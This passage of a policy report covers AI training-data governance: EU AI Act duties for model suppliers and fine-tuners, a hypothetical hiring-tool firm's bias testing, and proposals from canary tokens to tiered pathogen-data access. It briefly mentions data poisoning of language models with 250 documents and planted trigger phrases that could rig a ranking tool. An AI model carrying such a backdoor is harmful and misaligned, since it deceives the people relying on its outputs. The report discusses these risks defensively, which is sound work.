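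Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes handling information according to its sensitivity. Developers would publish general facts about a model and share test results privately with customers. They could show the most sensitive records, such as those on data sources, to a regulator or an independent checker instead of the customer. This could ease the conflict between secrecy and compliance, but Schnurr acknowledges that the AI Act, which requires suppliers to help the customer, does not currently provide a stand-alone legal basis for it.

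Schnurr wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, in a project with support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though the views are Schnurr's own. Some of the proposals would reduce suppliers' obligations. For example, a supplier would have to help the maker of a high-risk system only if the two had a direct contract concerning that system. Suppliers further back would each pass information to their own customers. That is more practical than asking a small firm to find and negotiate with every supplier, but a single uncooperative company in the chain could stop the information from reaching the small firm.

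Developers can also avoid questions by prohibiting high-risk uses. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company that sells a finished AI system need not help another firm turn it into a high-risk one if the seller has clearly ruled out that change. The Act has no equivalent exception for suppliers of models and components. Schnurr thinks it should have one, except where the supplier knew about the high-risk use and accepted it. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a line in the terms of service is not enough under that draft if the company's marketing promotes the prohibited uses.

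A developer must either document its data well enough for employers and hospitals or turn those customers away. A developer that earns most of its money elsewhere may find it cheaper to turn them away. The firms that most need good documentation would then have fewer models to choose from.

### When does adapting a model make a firm its provider?

A firm that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified model, the provider of the product it builds, or both. The European Commission treats the firm as the modified model's provider only if it significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

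If the firm retrains all of a model's parameters, computation is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the threshold is about a third of the original tokens. For the largest Olmo 3 model, trained on about six trillion tokens, that would be about two trillion, which few firms would come near. If a firm cannot find out or estimate the original computation, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

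A firm above the threshold must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. When a firm fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, who controls the weights may help determine which of them made the modification. The guidelines are not binding, and Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, notes that the Commission will assess significant changes case by case.

Computation is a poor measure of how much new data can change a model. Maiwald and colleagues spent about $80 to restore most of what a filter had kept out of their largest protein model, and Souly and colleagues altered language models with 250 documents. For now, the main effect of the compute threshold is to spare small firms paperwork. The Commission expects few firms to reach it at present and says it may change its approach.

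A firm can also become responsible for a whole model without modifying it. Suppose a developer outside the EU releases a model there and clearly excludes its use in the EU. If another firm builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission considers that firm the model's provider. The firm would then need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, even though it did not collect that data and may be unable to inspect it. Reading the licence before choosing a model is an easy way to guard against this.

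A firm can become responsible for the finished product much more easily. If it builds an AI system and sells it under its own name, it is normally the system's provider, however little it changed the underlying model. If the system is high-risk, the firm must comply with Article 10 on data. A firm also takes on these duties if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one. A recruitment agency would do the last of these if it sold a general AI office assistant as a tool for ranking candidates.

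In that case, the assistant's original provider must normally give the agency technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failures, and provide access for testing. Legislators added these details in 2026, which should make it harder for a supplier to provide only marketing material. It is less clear how much a firm can change a high-risk system before the change counts as substantial. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on this in June.

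### Should the law put more duties on firms that adapt models?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, considers this question for powerful models. Its main concern is that someone could remove a model's safeguards or make it more capable of harm, even by accident. A government could regulate the firms that modify models, require the original developers to limit dangerous modifications, or rely on existing liability law and voluntary guidance.

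One proposal is to start with guidance for both original developers and firms that adapt models. When governments regulate original developers, they would also require them to reduce the risks from later changes. Firms that adapt models would face direct duties only if they could still raise risks to an unacceptable level, and those duties would target the firms concerned. The reasons for this order are mostly practical. Original developers are fewer and usually richer, while those who adapt models range from individuals to large corporations, and rules can burden the smallest most. However, an original developer that fears liability may prohibit harmless changes.

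The argument is less persuasive for ordinary problems of data quality. A model developer cannot know whether a hiring tool will treat nurses in Portugal fairly, because that depends on the examples the hiring firm adds and the jobs it covers. The firm that adapts the model is better placed to check. The EU's division of duties by purpose makes sense here, if the firm can get the information it needs.

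### What could a ten-person firm find out?

A hypothetical ten-person firm in Toronto downloads an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, trained on six trillion tokens, and fine-tunes it to rank job applicants for employers in the EU. Four employers supply 50,000 past applications in total, each labelled with whether the employer invited the applicant to an interview.

If each application is about 1,000 tokens long and the model goes through them three times, the firm trains on 150 million tokens. It would need about 13,000 times as many to reach the Commission's threshold, so it does not become the provider of a new general-purpose model. But it is the provider of a high-risk system, because it sells a tool for ranking applicants under its own name. Under the current timetable, it must comply with Article 10 from December 2027.

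| Subject | What the firm must show | What the model's developer can tell it | What it can test | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Where the applications came from and why employers collected them | The main sources of the pre-training data | Very little | Most of the individual documents |
| Coverage | Which jobs, countries and groups the applications represent | Which languages and kinds of text the model learned from | Accuracy for each language and type of job | Performance for groups with few applicants |
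| Labels | What an invitation to interview is supposed to measure | How people or models labelled the post-training data | Whether experienced recruiters agree with the old decisions | Whether the rejected applicants would have done well |
| Bias | What it looked for and what it did about it | Known limitations | Whether a different name changes an applicant's rank | Which pre-training texts caused a bias |
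| Lawful collection | How it handled the applicants' personal data | Its copyright policy | Nothing | Whether the developer had a right to use every item |

The labels are probably the biggest problem with the firm's own data. They record employers' decisions, including any prejudice in them, and a model that predicts those decisions well will repeat that prejudice. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool trained on ten years of applications, most of them from men. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The Toronto firm could ask several recruiters to reassess a sample without names, but nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed in the job.

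The firm also needs to check that it may use the applications at all. The applicants sent them to get a job, not to help another company build a product, so the firm needs a lawful basis for the new use and needs to know what the employers told the applicants. Checking this before training costs much less than deleting a finished model.

How much the firm can learn about the pre-training data depends on which model it chose. If it chose Olmo 3, it would know that Ai2 removed nearly all non-English web pages, so it should be wary of using the model to rank applications in Portuguese. With a less open model, it might have only the public summary. The two models could perform equally well on English benchmarks, so good documentation may be a reason to accept a slightly weaker model.

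The Act appears to give the firm a right to more, because suppliers must agree in writing on what they will provide, and this duty covers even open-source general-purpose models. But the firm accepted a standard licence when it downloaded the files, and it has nobody to negotiate with. Under Schnurr's proposal, the developer would owe the firm nothing, since they have no direct contract about the hiring tool. The firm can complain to the AI Office if it thinks a developer has broken its duties, but this is a slow way to get an answer before launch. According to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has relied mainly on compliance discussions with developers.

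A firm can test for bias without access to the pre-training data. It could take 1,000 applications and make two copies of each, identical except for the applicant's name, which is typically French in one copy and typically North African in the other. If the names made no difference, the copy with the French name should rank higher in about 500 pairs, and chance alone would usually keep that number between 469 and 531. If it ranked higher in 560 pairs, the firm would have strong evidence of bias.

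Such a result is plausible. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three language models on CVs and job descriptions. The models significantly favoured names associated with White people in 85.1% of comparisons and those associated with women in only 11.1%.

Running the same test on the original model, without the fine-tuning, would help the firm find the cause. If that model already favors applicants with French names, at least part of the bias comes from the developer's data. If the bias appears only after fine-tuning, the employers' past decisions are the more likely source, and the firm can change the examples or labels. Deleting all names from the applications would easily remove the difference this test measures, but a school or sports club could still reveal an applicant's background to the tool.

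To find those subtler biases, the firm would need data on real applicants' ethnicity, which the Act lets it use only where artificial data would be inadequate. So the paired names are a good place to start, and their limits may help justify asking for the sensitive data.

Some risks would remain after this work. The firm could not rule out a planted phrase that pushes an application to the top of the list. It also could not establish that the original developer collected its data lawfully. The EDPB expects organisations that use somebody else's model to make an appropriate assessment of this, but for a small firm that may mean reading the public summary and checking whether a court or regulator has ruled against the developer.

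### Which data practices are worth paying for?

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed the best-known format for documenting datasets, a standard set of questions about a dataset's purpose and contents, how its creators collected and cleaned the data, and who will maintain it. Boyd (2021) tested the idea in *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*. She gave 23 participants a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and gave 11 of them a datasheet as well. Those with the datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often. The experiment was small, and delaying a product to fix a problem is harder than noticing the problem in a laboratory.

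Many curators leave the most useful parts of their documentation blank. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Even in the popular datasets, the section on risks and limitations made up only about 2% of the text. A buyer should therefore read that section first and ask about anything missing.

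Documentation is fairly cheap if a company starts early. Researchers advising the Commission in 2021 estimated that, for a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop, meeting the proposed AI Act's data requirements would cost about €2,800, and documentation and record-keeping would cost about €4,400. The €2,800 estimate looks low for a company that has to collect new data. Setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, which could be a serious obstacle for the Toronto firm, though the Act lets companies adapt that system to their size.

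Provenance records are most useful when something goes wrong. If one of the four employers had no right to share its applications, the firm would need to know which 12,000 examples to remove and which versions of the model were trained on them. Without that record, it might have to discard everything. Keeping the record takes little effort when the data arrives, since the firm only has to label each batch with its source, date and licence, and keep those labels through every later step.

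Copying the provenance details from a public website is not enough. *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources and found that, on popular hosting sites, more than 70% of licences were missing and more than 50% were wrong. A small firm cannot repeat that audit for every dataset, but it can check the original source of the few it relies on most.

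Buyers can use contracts with data vendors to get information that no test of the data would reveal. A useful contract would tell the buyer what instructions annotators received, which countries they worked in and how much they earned, and would let the buyer examine a random sample of labels. It should also require the vendor to report changes, such as replacing annotators with a model, because the buyer may not know to ask about them. The AI Office can recommend standard terms for contracts with suppliers to high-risk systems, which would help small firms that cannot afford to draft their own.

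It is hard to tell how well such terms work, since most contracts are confidential. The interviews with curators suggest that vendors often resist these terms. A vendor's promise to pay for any legal damage is worth only as much as the vendor can afford, so a small vendor's guarantee may be less useful than the right to inspect its work. The realistic option for a firm with little bargaining power may be to choose a more open vendor and pay somewhat more.

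Subgroup tests have the strongest evidence of changing what companies do. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru published error rates for three companies' software that guessed the sex of people in photographs, and found that it performed worst on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training data. Amazon's software, which the first audit had not covered, had an error rate of 31% for darker-skinned women.

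Publicity probably accounted for much of the effect, so a private test may achieve less. The Toronto firm can run its paired-name test in an afternoon for very little money. Testing on real applicants from small groups would cost much more, because the firm would first have to find enough of them.

The last practice is to record the reasons for important choices as the team makes them. Zhao and colleagues point out that existing documentation can omit decisions and trade-offs made before or during collection. A short entry might record that the firm removed applications under 100 words because the model ranked them erratically, and that this removed 9% of all applications but 20% of those for warehouse jobs. Such an entry takes a few minutes to write and would show an inspector that the firm had noticed the side effect.

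Such notes can also hurt the company. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the plaintiffs' lawyers used employees' internal messages about pirated books as evidence. A lawyer might therefore advise the Toronto firm to write less. But Article 10 will require the firm to account for its design choices, and few people can reliably remember two years later why they removed a particular set of applications.

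## Which proposals would bring data practices under regulation, and would they work?

A small firm can document its own data, but it can't make anyone further up the supply chain do the same. Several proposals would make them do so, ranging from hidden markers in dangerous documents to licences covering millions of books. The most promising apply to data that is expensive to produce and not yet public. They work less well for ordinary web text, which anyone can copy.

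### Do thresholds based on size miss the role of data?

In *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), Gupta, Walker and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that governments use the wrong measures to decide which AI models to regulate. Laws such as California's SB 53 single out models by the computation used to train them, and some policies use the number of parameters instead. The researchers object that the computation needed for a given result keeps falling, and that a small model with the right data can match a large one at a particular task.

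Their main example is image segmentation, in which a model marks the part of a picture that fits a description, such as "the man in the red hat". The score is the area shared by the model's region and the correct one, as a percentage of the total area the two cover. On a standard test, UniLSeg, a model with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7, while PaliGemma, a Google model with 3 billion, scored 73.4.

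This shows that parameter count is a poor guide to ability at one task, but the difference may not be due to data, because the models also differ in design and purpose. UniLSeg specialises in segmentation, while PaliGemma handles many tasks involving images and text. A better test would keep the model the same and change the data. Gupta and colleagues cite one such test, in which a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model started well behind GPT-3.5 and overtook it after extra training on answering questions from supplied documents.

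They also report that the accuracy of image classifiers on a well-known test rose from 81.8% to 84.4% within a year, while the classifiers used 42% less computation. But the 42% refers to the computation needed to classify one picture, whereas legal thresholds count the computation used for training.

Biological models are a stronger example. The largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained had 3 billion parameters and learned from about 315 billion tokens. Training it took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations by the usual rule of thumb, or one part in 18,000 of California's threshold. Biosecurity researchers worry that someone might use specialised models of this size to help design a pathogen, and a law triggered by the amount of computation would not cover these models.

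Gupta and colleagues would start by applying existing laws on personal information, child abuse images and classified material to training data. They also want standard documentation that ranks the risky information in each dataset, and tests that assess a model and its data together. For each task, the tests would measure whether answers have the right form (fluency) and whether they are correct. The team suspects that a model's size limits its performance until it becomes fluent, and that its data limits performance afterwards. A developer whose model was too good at a dangerous task could then shrink the model or remove specific data. The framework was still in development in 2024, and the team acknowledges that fluency and correctness partly overlap.

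The same paper identifies a problem for any rule about dangerous data. A model can combine harmless facts from its training data into something new. If it were trained on a physics textbook and a chemistry textbook, it might work out how to build a toy rocket that neither book describes, and no sensible filter would remove either book. This problem has grown since 2024 because models have become much better at reasoning.

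### Could data owners mark dangerous documents?

Hausenloy and colleagues propose five more specific measures, beginning with canary tokens, which are unique strings of characters hidden in documents. A laboratory publishing hazardous research would insert a random string and register it with a regulator. The regulator would privately give the list of strings to developers, who would have to search their data and discard any document containing one. The search would cost little, and nobody would have to judge the content of trillions of words. People who write tests for AI models already use similar strings to ask developers to leave the test questions out of training data.

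The main weakness is that data is easy to copy without the marker and, as with markers meant to reveal training, most documents already online have none. The list itself would also be dangerous, since anyone who obtained it could use the strings to search for the documents that authorities consider most hazardous.

### Should a law require developers to filter their data?

Under mandatory filtering, government safety agencies would define what developers must remove, developers would run the filters, and auditors would check that the filters worked. Hausenloy and colleagues expect small specialised models to keep the cost down and note that filtering can improve a model's quality as well as its safety.

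The filtering experiments suggest that a mandate could keep a narrow subject out of a model, but that a small amount of further training could put it back. Developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for publishing a model's weights, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the protein experiments. A legal requirement to filter might strengthen the false confidence that this makes publication safe. A mandate's value therefore depends on whether someone also controls access to the missing data.

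A mandate would also let officials decide what a model may learn. China's list of 31 risks shows how a safety filter can serve political control. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that people disagree about what is harmful, and that a model may need to be trained on racist text to recognise and counter racism. They would open filtering decisions to public oversight. Such oversight is harder for data on biological weapons, because a detailed public list of what to remove could help an attacker. A law limited to a few types of pathogen data would leave officials much less room for abuse than one covering "harmful content".

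Legislators would also have to decide how specific to make the duty. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with general principles for the most advanced models, supervise developers closely, and probably add more specific rules as regulators learn. A principle might require developers to prevent a model from giving real help with biological weapons, while a rule might require them to remove every document that contains two terms from a list.

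The general version would permit an alternative to filtering that Maiwald and colleagues describe. A developer trains a model so that it stores dangerous knowledge in a small group of parameters, then deletes those parameters before release. The developer can keep the complete model for trusted researchers. A law that required developers to remove documents containing that knowledge would prohibit this technique, even if it worked better than filtering. But general principles are harder to enforce and give developers less certainty, which is a particular problem for firms without lawyers.

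### What would confidential reports add?

Public summaries of training data are vague partly because competitors can read them. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that large developers and data vendors disclose their datasets confidentially to a government auditor. Reports would cover the size, sources and composition of each dataset, how the company filtered it, and any major changes. The auditor could ask for the share of medical photographs showing darker skin, for instance, without publishing the photographs or their source.

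The United States briefly had a related requirement. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of certain powerful models to report to the government on training, testing and data ownership, according to *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The Belfer Center report recommends that Congress require developers of frontier models to disclose the categories of biological data they use. These disclosures would be far easier to review than a report on every dataset, though they might reveal little about any particular dataset.

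A regulator would need skilled staff to understand full reports, and secure computers to store them, because a collection of many companies' data secrets would attract thieves. It would also have trouble detecting what a developer had left out.

Hausenloy and colleagues would apply the duty only to companies that spend more than a set amount on training, to spare small companies the cost. A protein model that is cheap to train would then be exempt, so the objection from Gupta and colleagues applies again. A threshold based on the type of data could cover such a model, for example by including any model trained on large amounts of viral data. But university laboratories would then have to file reports too, so the government would need to keep the form short.

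### Can governments control who gets the data?

Another of the five measures would require developers and vendors to secure datasets by encrypting them, restricting access and undergoing security audits, as many developers already do for model weights. The requirement would also cover the software that generates synthetic data. Someone who stole a developer's pre-training data might be able to build a similar model, and a rival could use stolen post-training data to improve its own. Companies already have a commercial reason to prevent such theft, so the rule would mainly affect careless ones.

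Security measures cannot protect data that is already public. Attackers can also sometimes extract training text by querying the finished model, and Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that few defences work well. A duty to secure every dataset would conflict with the practice of open developers such as Ai2, which publishes its data so that others can study it.

In September 2026, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced a narrower bill that would direct the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to strengthen protections for biotechnology and sensitive genetic data (Starks, 2026, *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA*). The bill is meant to protect data from attackers, so it would do little to change what the data's owners train on.

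Hausenloy and colleagues also propose "know your customer" checks like those banks use against money laundering. A data vendor would verify the identity of anyone buying a large or sensitive dataset, keep a record, and report the buyer to the government. The regulator would set the purchase size that triggers a check. A buyer could evade these checks by splitting an order between several companies or buying through an intermediary. People can also download free datasets without an identity check.

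The proposal would introduce all five measures in stages. Canary tokens would come first, to show how much unauthorised use occurs. Reporting and identity checks would follow, and governments would add compulsory filtering and security only if necessary. This keeps early costs low, but tokens reveal only the misuse of marked documents, so governments might wrongly conclude from the first stage that there is little to worry about.

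In examining the broader case for regulating data suppliers, Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a few companies dominate some markets. They cite an analysis describing Scale AI and Surge AI as a duopoly that serves about a dozen leading AI developers. A regulator could therefore supervise much of the expert annotation behind the best-known models by inspecting a handful of firms. Governments can also build on existing privacy laws. Several US states already require data brokers, which trade in personal information, to register, and California's Delete Act aims to let residents ask all of them, in a single request, to delete their information.

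A supplier would be difficult to define. A narrow definition could miss companies that scrape the web, while a broad one could impose duties on Wikipedia or individual bloggers. Compliance costs would also favour the largest vendors and might leave developers with even fewer to choose from. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that rules on suppliers are most useful when the harm is closely linked to the data, as with privacy violations, and when the main sources are few and easy to identify.

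Suppliers can also move abroad, or developers can buy from foreign ones. A government could respond by requiring any developer that sells a model in the country to use vendors that meet the government's standards. The EU's copyright duty already works roughly this way. Such a rule would still not cover curators who give their data away.

Synthetic data creates a larger gap, since a developer that generates its own text may not need a supplier. In 2024 Hausenloy and colleagues thought synthetic data was not yet a viable replacement for human data. By 2026 much of the pre-training data for the *K2-Horizon* models was synthetic. Rules on the model that generates the data could help, but that model may be able to produce dangerous material before its developer adds safeguards, and models outside the rules could produce it at any time. Supplier rules will probably stay effective longer for data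 that depends on physical measurements, because somebody usually has to do an experiment to find out whether a model's plausible account of it is right.

### Could access controls keep dangerous biological data out of models?

Biological measurements are a better target for regulation than most text. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data about viruses. The proposal excludes existing data because nobody can recall copies already on thousands of computers.

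| Level | Main kinds of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Data on how animal viruses move between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | Data on how human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use, in a secure research environment |
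| 4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known strains | Screening in advance, in the most closely monitored environment |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data and take away only the results that pass a check. OpenSAFELY does this for health records in England. Training an AI model this way is harder, because a model trained on the most hazardous data might have to stay inside the environment. Existing environments were also not designed for very large training runs. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform, with user fees covering its running costs, so that small laboratories can comply.

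An independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics, would write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review each classification by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The deadline and the right to appeal respond to problems at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, where committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data. Some scientists have found those decisions arbitrary and very hard to challenge. The rules would also cover private laboratories, which US research safety policies have often missed because those policies apply only to institutions that receive government money.

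Developers currently make these choices alone. Jassi Pannu, a member of the team, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data is dangerous, so some developers guess. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model did poorly on tests involving human viruses. When researchers trained it further on some of the missing viruses, its predictions improved. Access controls could make that kind of retraining harder, and Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this could make it safer for developers to publish their models.

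Bloomfield and colleagues assign measurements of what a virus does to higher levels because they think such measurements are more dangerous for training than the virus's genetic sequence alone. But they acknowledge that several models predict how well viruses function from sequences alone. If sequences turn out to be enough, the levels would need revision, and controls on new data would come too late for the many sequences already in open databases. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also supports managed access to future datasets, says it is unclear whether controls on human pathogens alone would be broad enough.

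Controls could also slow the response to an epidemic, a problem raised in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak, but someone has to recognise the outbreak first. Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, when China had confirmed only 41 cases, and the World Health Organization did not declare an international emergency until 30 January. Under the proposed levels, the genome would probably have started at level 1. An exemption that depended on the emergency declaration would have come 19 days after the genome was published, so officials would need the power to release data on a much earlier warning.

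Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, report that more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of biological AI after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Governments have moved more slowly than scientists. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues find that the United States has no federal framework for judging the risks of biological training data. They recommend extending the tiered system that the NIH uses for human genetic data and considering export controls on some datasets. A commission set up by Congress had already recommended a central office to manage and secure biological data in April 2025.

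One existing US control applies even earlier, to the equipment that produces data. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports of some advanced laboratory instruments, partly to limit the datasets that rival countries could generate. The Trump administration has kept the restrictions. Officials can track a shipment of machines more easily than a file, though other countries may learn to build the machines themselves. Data controls also depend on other countries, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the controls they propose will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

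### Does US free-speech law allow limits on data?

The xAI case concerns whether a state can make developers describe their data, but a law that stops people from sharing data raises a different First Amendment problem. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for use in marketing unless the doctor agreed. Drug companies used the records to tailor their sales pitches. The court stated that the "creation and dissemination of information are speech".

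Curl and Rozenshtein warn that restrictions on collecting, selling or using training data could face similar challenges. *Sorrell* does not make every such restriction unlawful. Vermont had restricted the use of records for marketing while letting many other people, including researchers, use the same records. The court suggested that a more consistent privacy law, allowing disclosure in only a few justified cases, would have been easier to defend.

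That reasoning probably favours narrow data rules over broad ones. A government has a very strong interest in preventing a pandemic, and the proposed levels would leave most biological data open. But a rule for private laboratories would restrict information because of its subject, and courts usually review such restrictions more strictly. A requirement to filter "harmful" text from every model's training data would be much harder to justify. Courts would also have to decide how far training a model counts as speech.

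The government has more freedom with its own databases and grants. It could require identity checks before anyone downloads hazardous data from a federal archive, or make grant recipients use a secure platform. These conditions would avoid much of the constitutional risk but would not cover private laboratories that take no government money, which is the gap Bloomfield and colleagues want to close.

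### Would collective licences or public datasets help?

Other proposals would make good data easier to obtain. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a plan by the legal scholar Johan Axhamn for extended collective licensing of copyrighted works. An organisation that represents many authors negotiates a licence with AI developers, and the law extends it to similar authors who are not members, though they can usually opt out. The developer makes one payment, which the organisation divides, instead of negotiating billions of separate permissions.

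If a developer paid $120 million a year for a collection of 60 million works, each work would earn an average of $2 before administrative costs. That might satisfy a publisher with 100,000 titles, which would receive about $200,000, but a novelist with three would receive about $6. Paying more for works that developers use more would be fairer, but it would require detailed records that developers are reluctant to share.

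A licence would give curators a wider choice of recent books and journalism, as would a broad reading of fair use, but neither would require a representative selection. A flat fee would also favour large developers. In December 2025 a committee appointed by India's government proposed a compulsory licence that would charge developers a share of their revenue, which a new company could more easily afford. Spain's culture ministry published a draft decree on extended licences for AI in November 2024, but withdrew it two months later after artists objected. In the United States, developers will have little reason to pay if higher courts agree that training on lawfully acquired books is fair use.

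Governments can also supply data. The Trump administration's Genesis Mission, announced in November 2025, is meant to put federal scientific archives on one platform, which could help universities and small companies that cannot afford to build their own datasets. Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would have the energy secretary create a single entry point for high-quality biological data. The bill's sponsor, Todd Young, says it would speed up research, preserve privacy protections and keep the data from the Chinese Communist Party.

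Funding a public dataset is one of the few proposals that could directly improve representation. A health ministry could pay for photographs of skin cancers from every part of a country, obtain consent, and have specialists check the labels. If it spent $500,000 and ten companies used the dataset, each would save much of the cost of collecting its own. But no company would have to use it, and it would become outdated unless the government kept paying to maintain it. Officials would again influence what models learn, though developers could add other sources if they disagreed with the selection.

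### Should annotation have its own labour standards?

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies, has published voluntary guidelines for companies that hire annotators. The guidelines recommend paying at least a local living wage, testing a task before giving it to many workers, and providing clear instructions and a way to ask questions. A government could make these practices compulsory for developers, even when a vendor employs the workers. Developers could then not treat pay as solely the vendor's responsibility, as OpenAI did with Sama.

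The extra cost would often be modest. Raising pay from $2 to $4 an hour for 100,000 hours of work would add $200,000, which a large developer could easily afford. A small firm needing 500 hours would pay $1,000 more. Expert annotators already earn far more than a living wage, so the rule would barely affect them.

Clearer instructions and more time might also improve the labels, but higher pay alone may not, so the main reason for a pay standard is to protect workers. Inspectors could compare payroll records with what workers report, which is much easier than checking trillions of words of training data. They would need help from foreign authorities for work done abroad, unless the law made the developer prove that its vendors complied.

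A labour standard could also encourage developers to replace human labellers with models, because it would raise the price of human labels but not of model-written ones. Some workers would no longer have to read violent material, but others would lose their income. Legislators could reduce the incentive by requiring developers to test the quality of both kinds of label, but model-written labels would probably still be cheaper.

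### How do the proposals compare?

The ratings for checking compliance assume that the regulator can inspect company records.

| Proposal | Curation stage reached | Harm addressed | Ability to check compliance | Burden on small developers | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models and data together | Filtering, documentation | Dangerous abilities | Low until reliable tests exist | Medium | Research proposal |
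| Markers in hazardous documents | Filtering | Dangerous knowledge | High for marked copies, low for others | Low | Proposal |
| Mandatory filtering | Filtering | Dangerous knowledge | Medium | High without shared tools | China sets content limits; proposal for frontier models |
| Confidential dataset reports | Documentation | Poor oversight of data | Medium, since omissions are hard to find | Low with an exemption, otherwise high | EU regulators can request documentation; US reporting order rescinded in 2025 |
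| Dataset security | Storage and sharing | Theft and misuse | High | Medium | US bill on biotechnology and genetic data, September 2026 |
| Identity checks by vendors | Sharing | Secret purchases of sensitive data | Medium for sales, none for free downloads | Low for buyers, medium for vendors | Proposal |
| Registration of data brokers | Collection, sharing | Privacy violations | Medium | Low for most developers | Law in several US states |
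| Tiered access to new pathogen data | Collection, sharing | Help with biological weapons | High inside secure platforms, low after a leak | High without public funding | NIH has tiers for human genetic data; proposal for pathogens |
| Collective licensing | Collection | Unpaid use of copyrighted work | Medium | Depends on whether fees follow revenue | Proposed in India; draft withdrawn in Spain |
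| Public datasets | Collection, annotation, documentation | Unrepresentative or costly data | High for the dataset, but use is voluntary | Reduces costs | Genesis Mission announced in 2025; US Senate bill, June 2026 |
| Labour standards | Annotation | Low pay and harmful working conditions | High at home, lower abroad | Usually low | Voluntary guidelines; EU rules on platform work |
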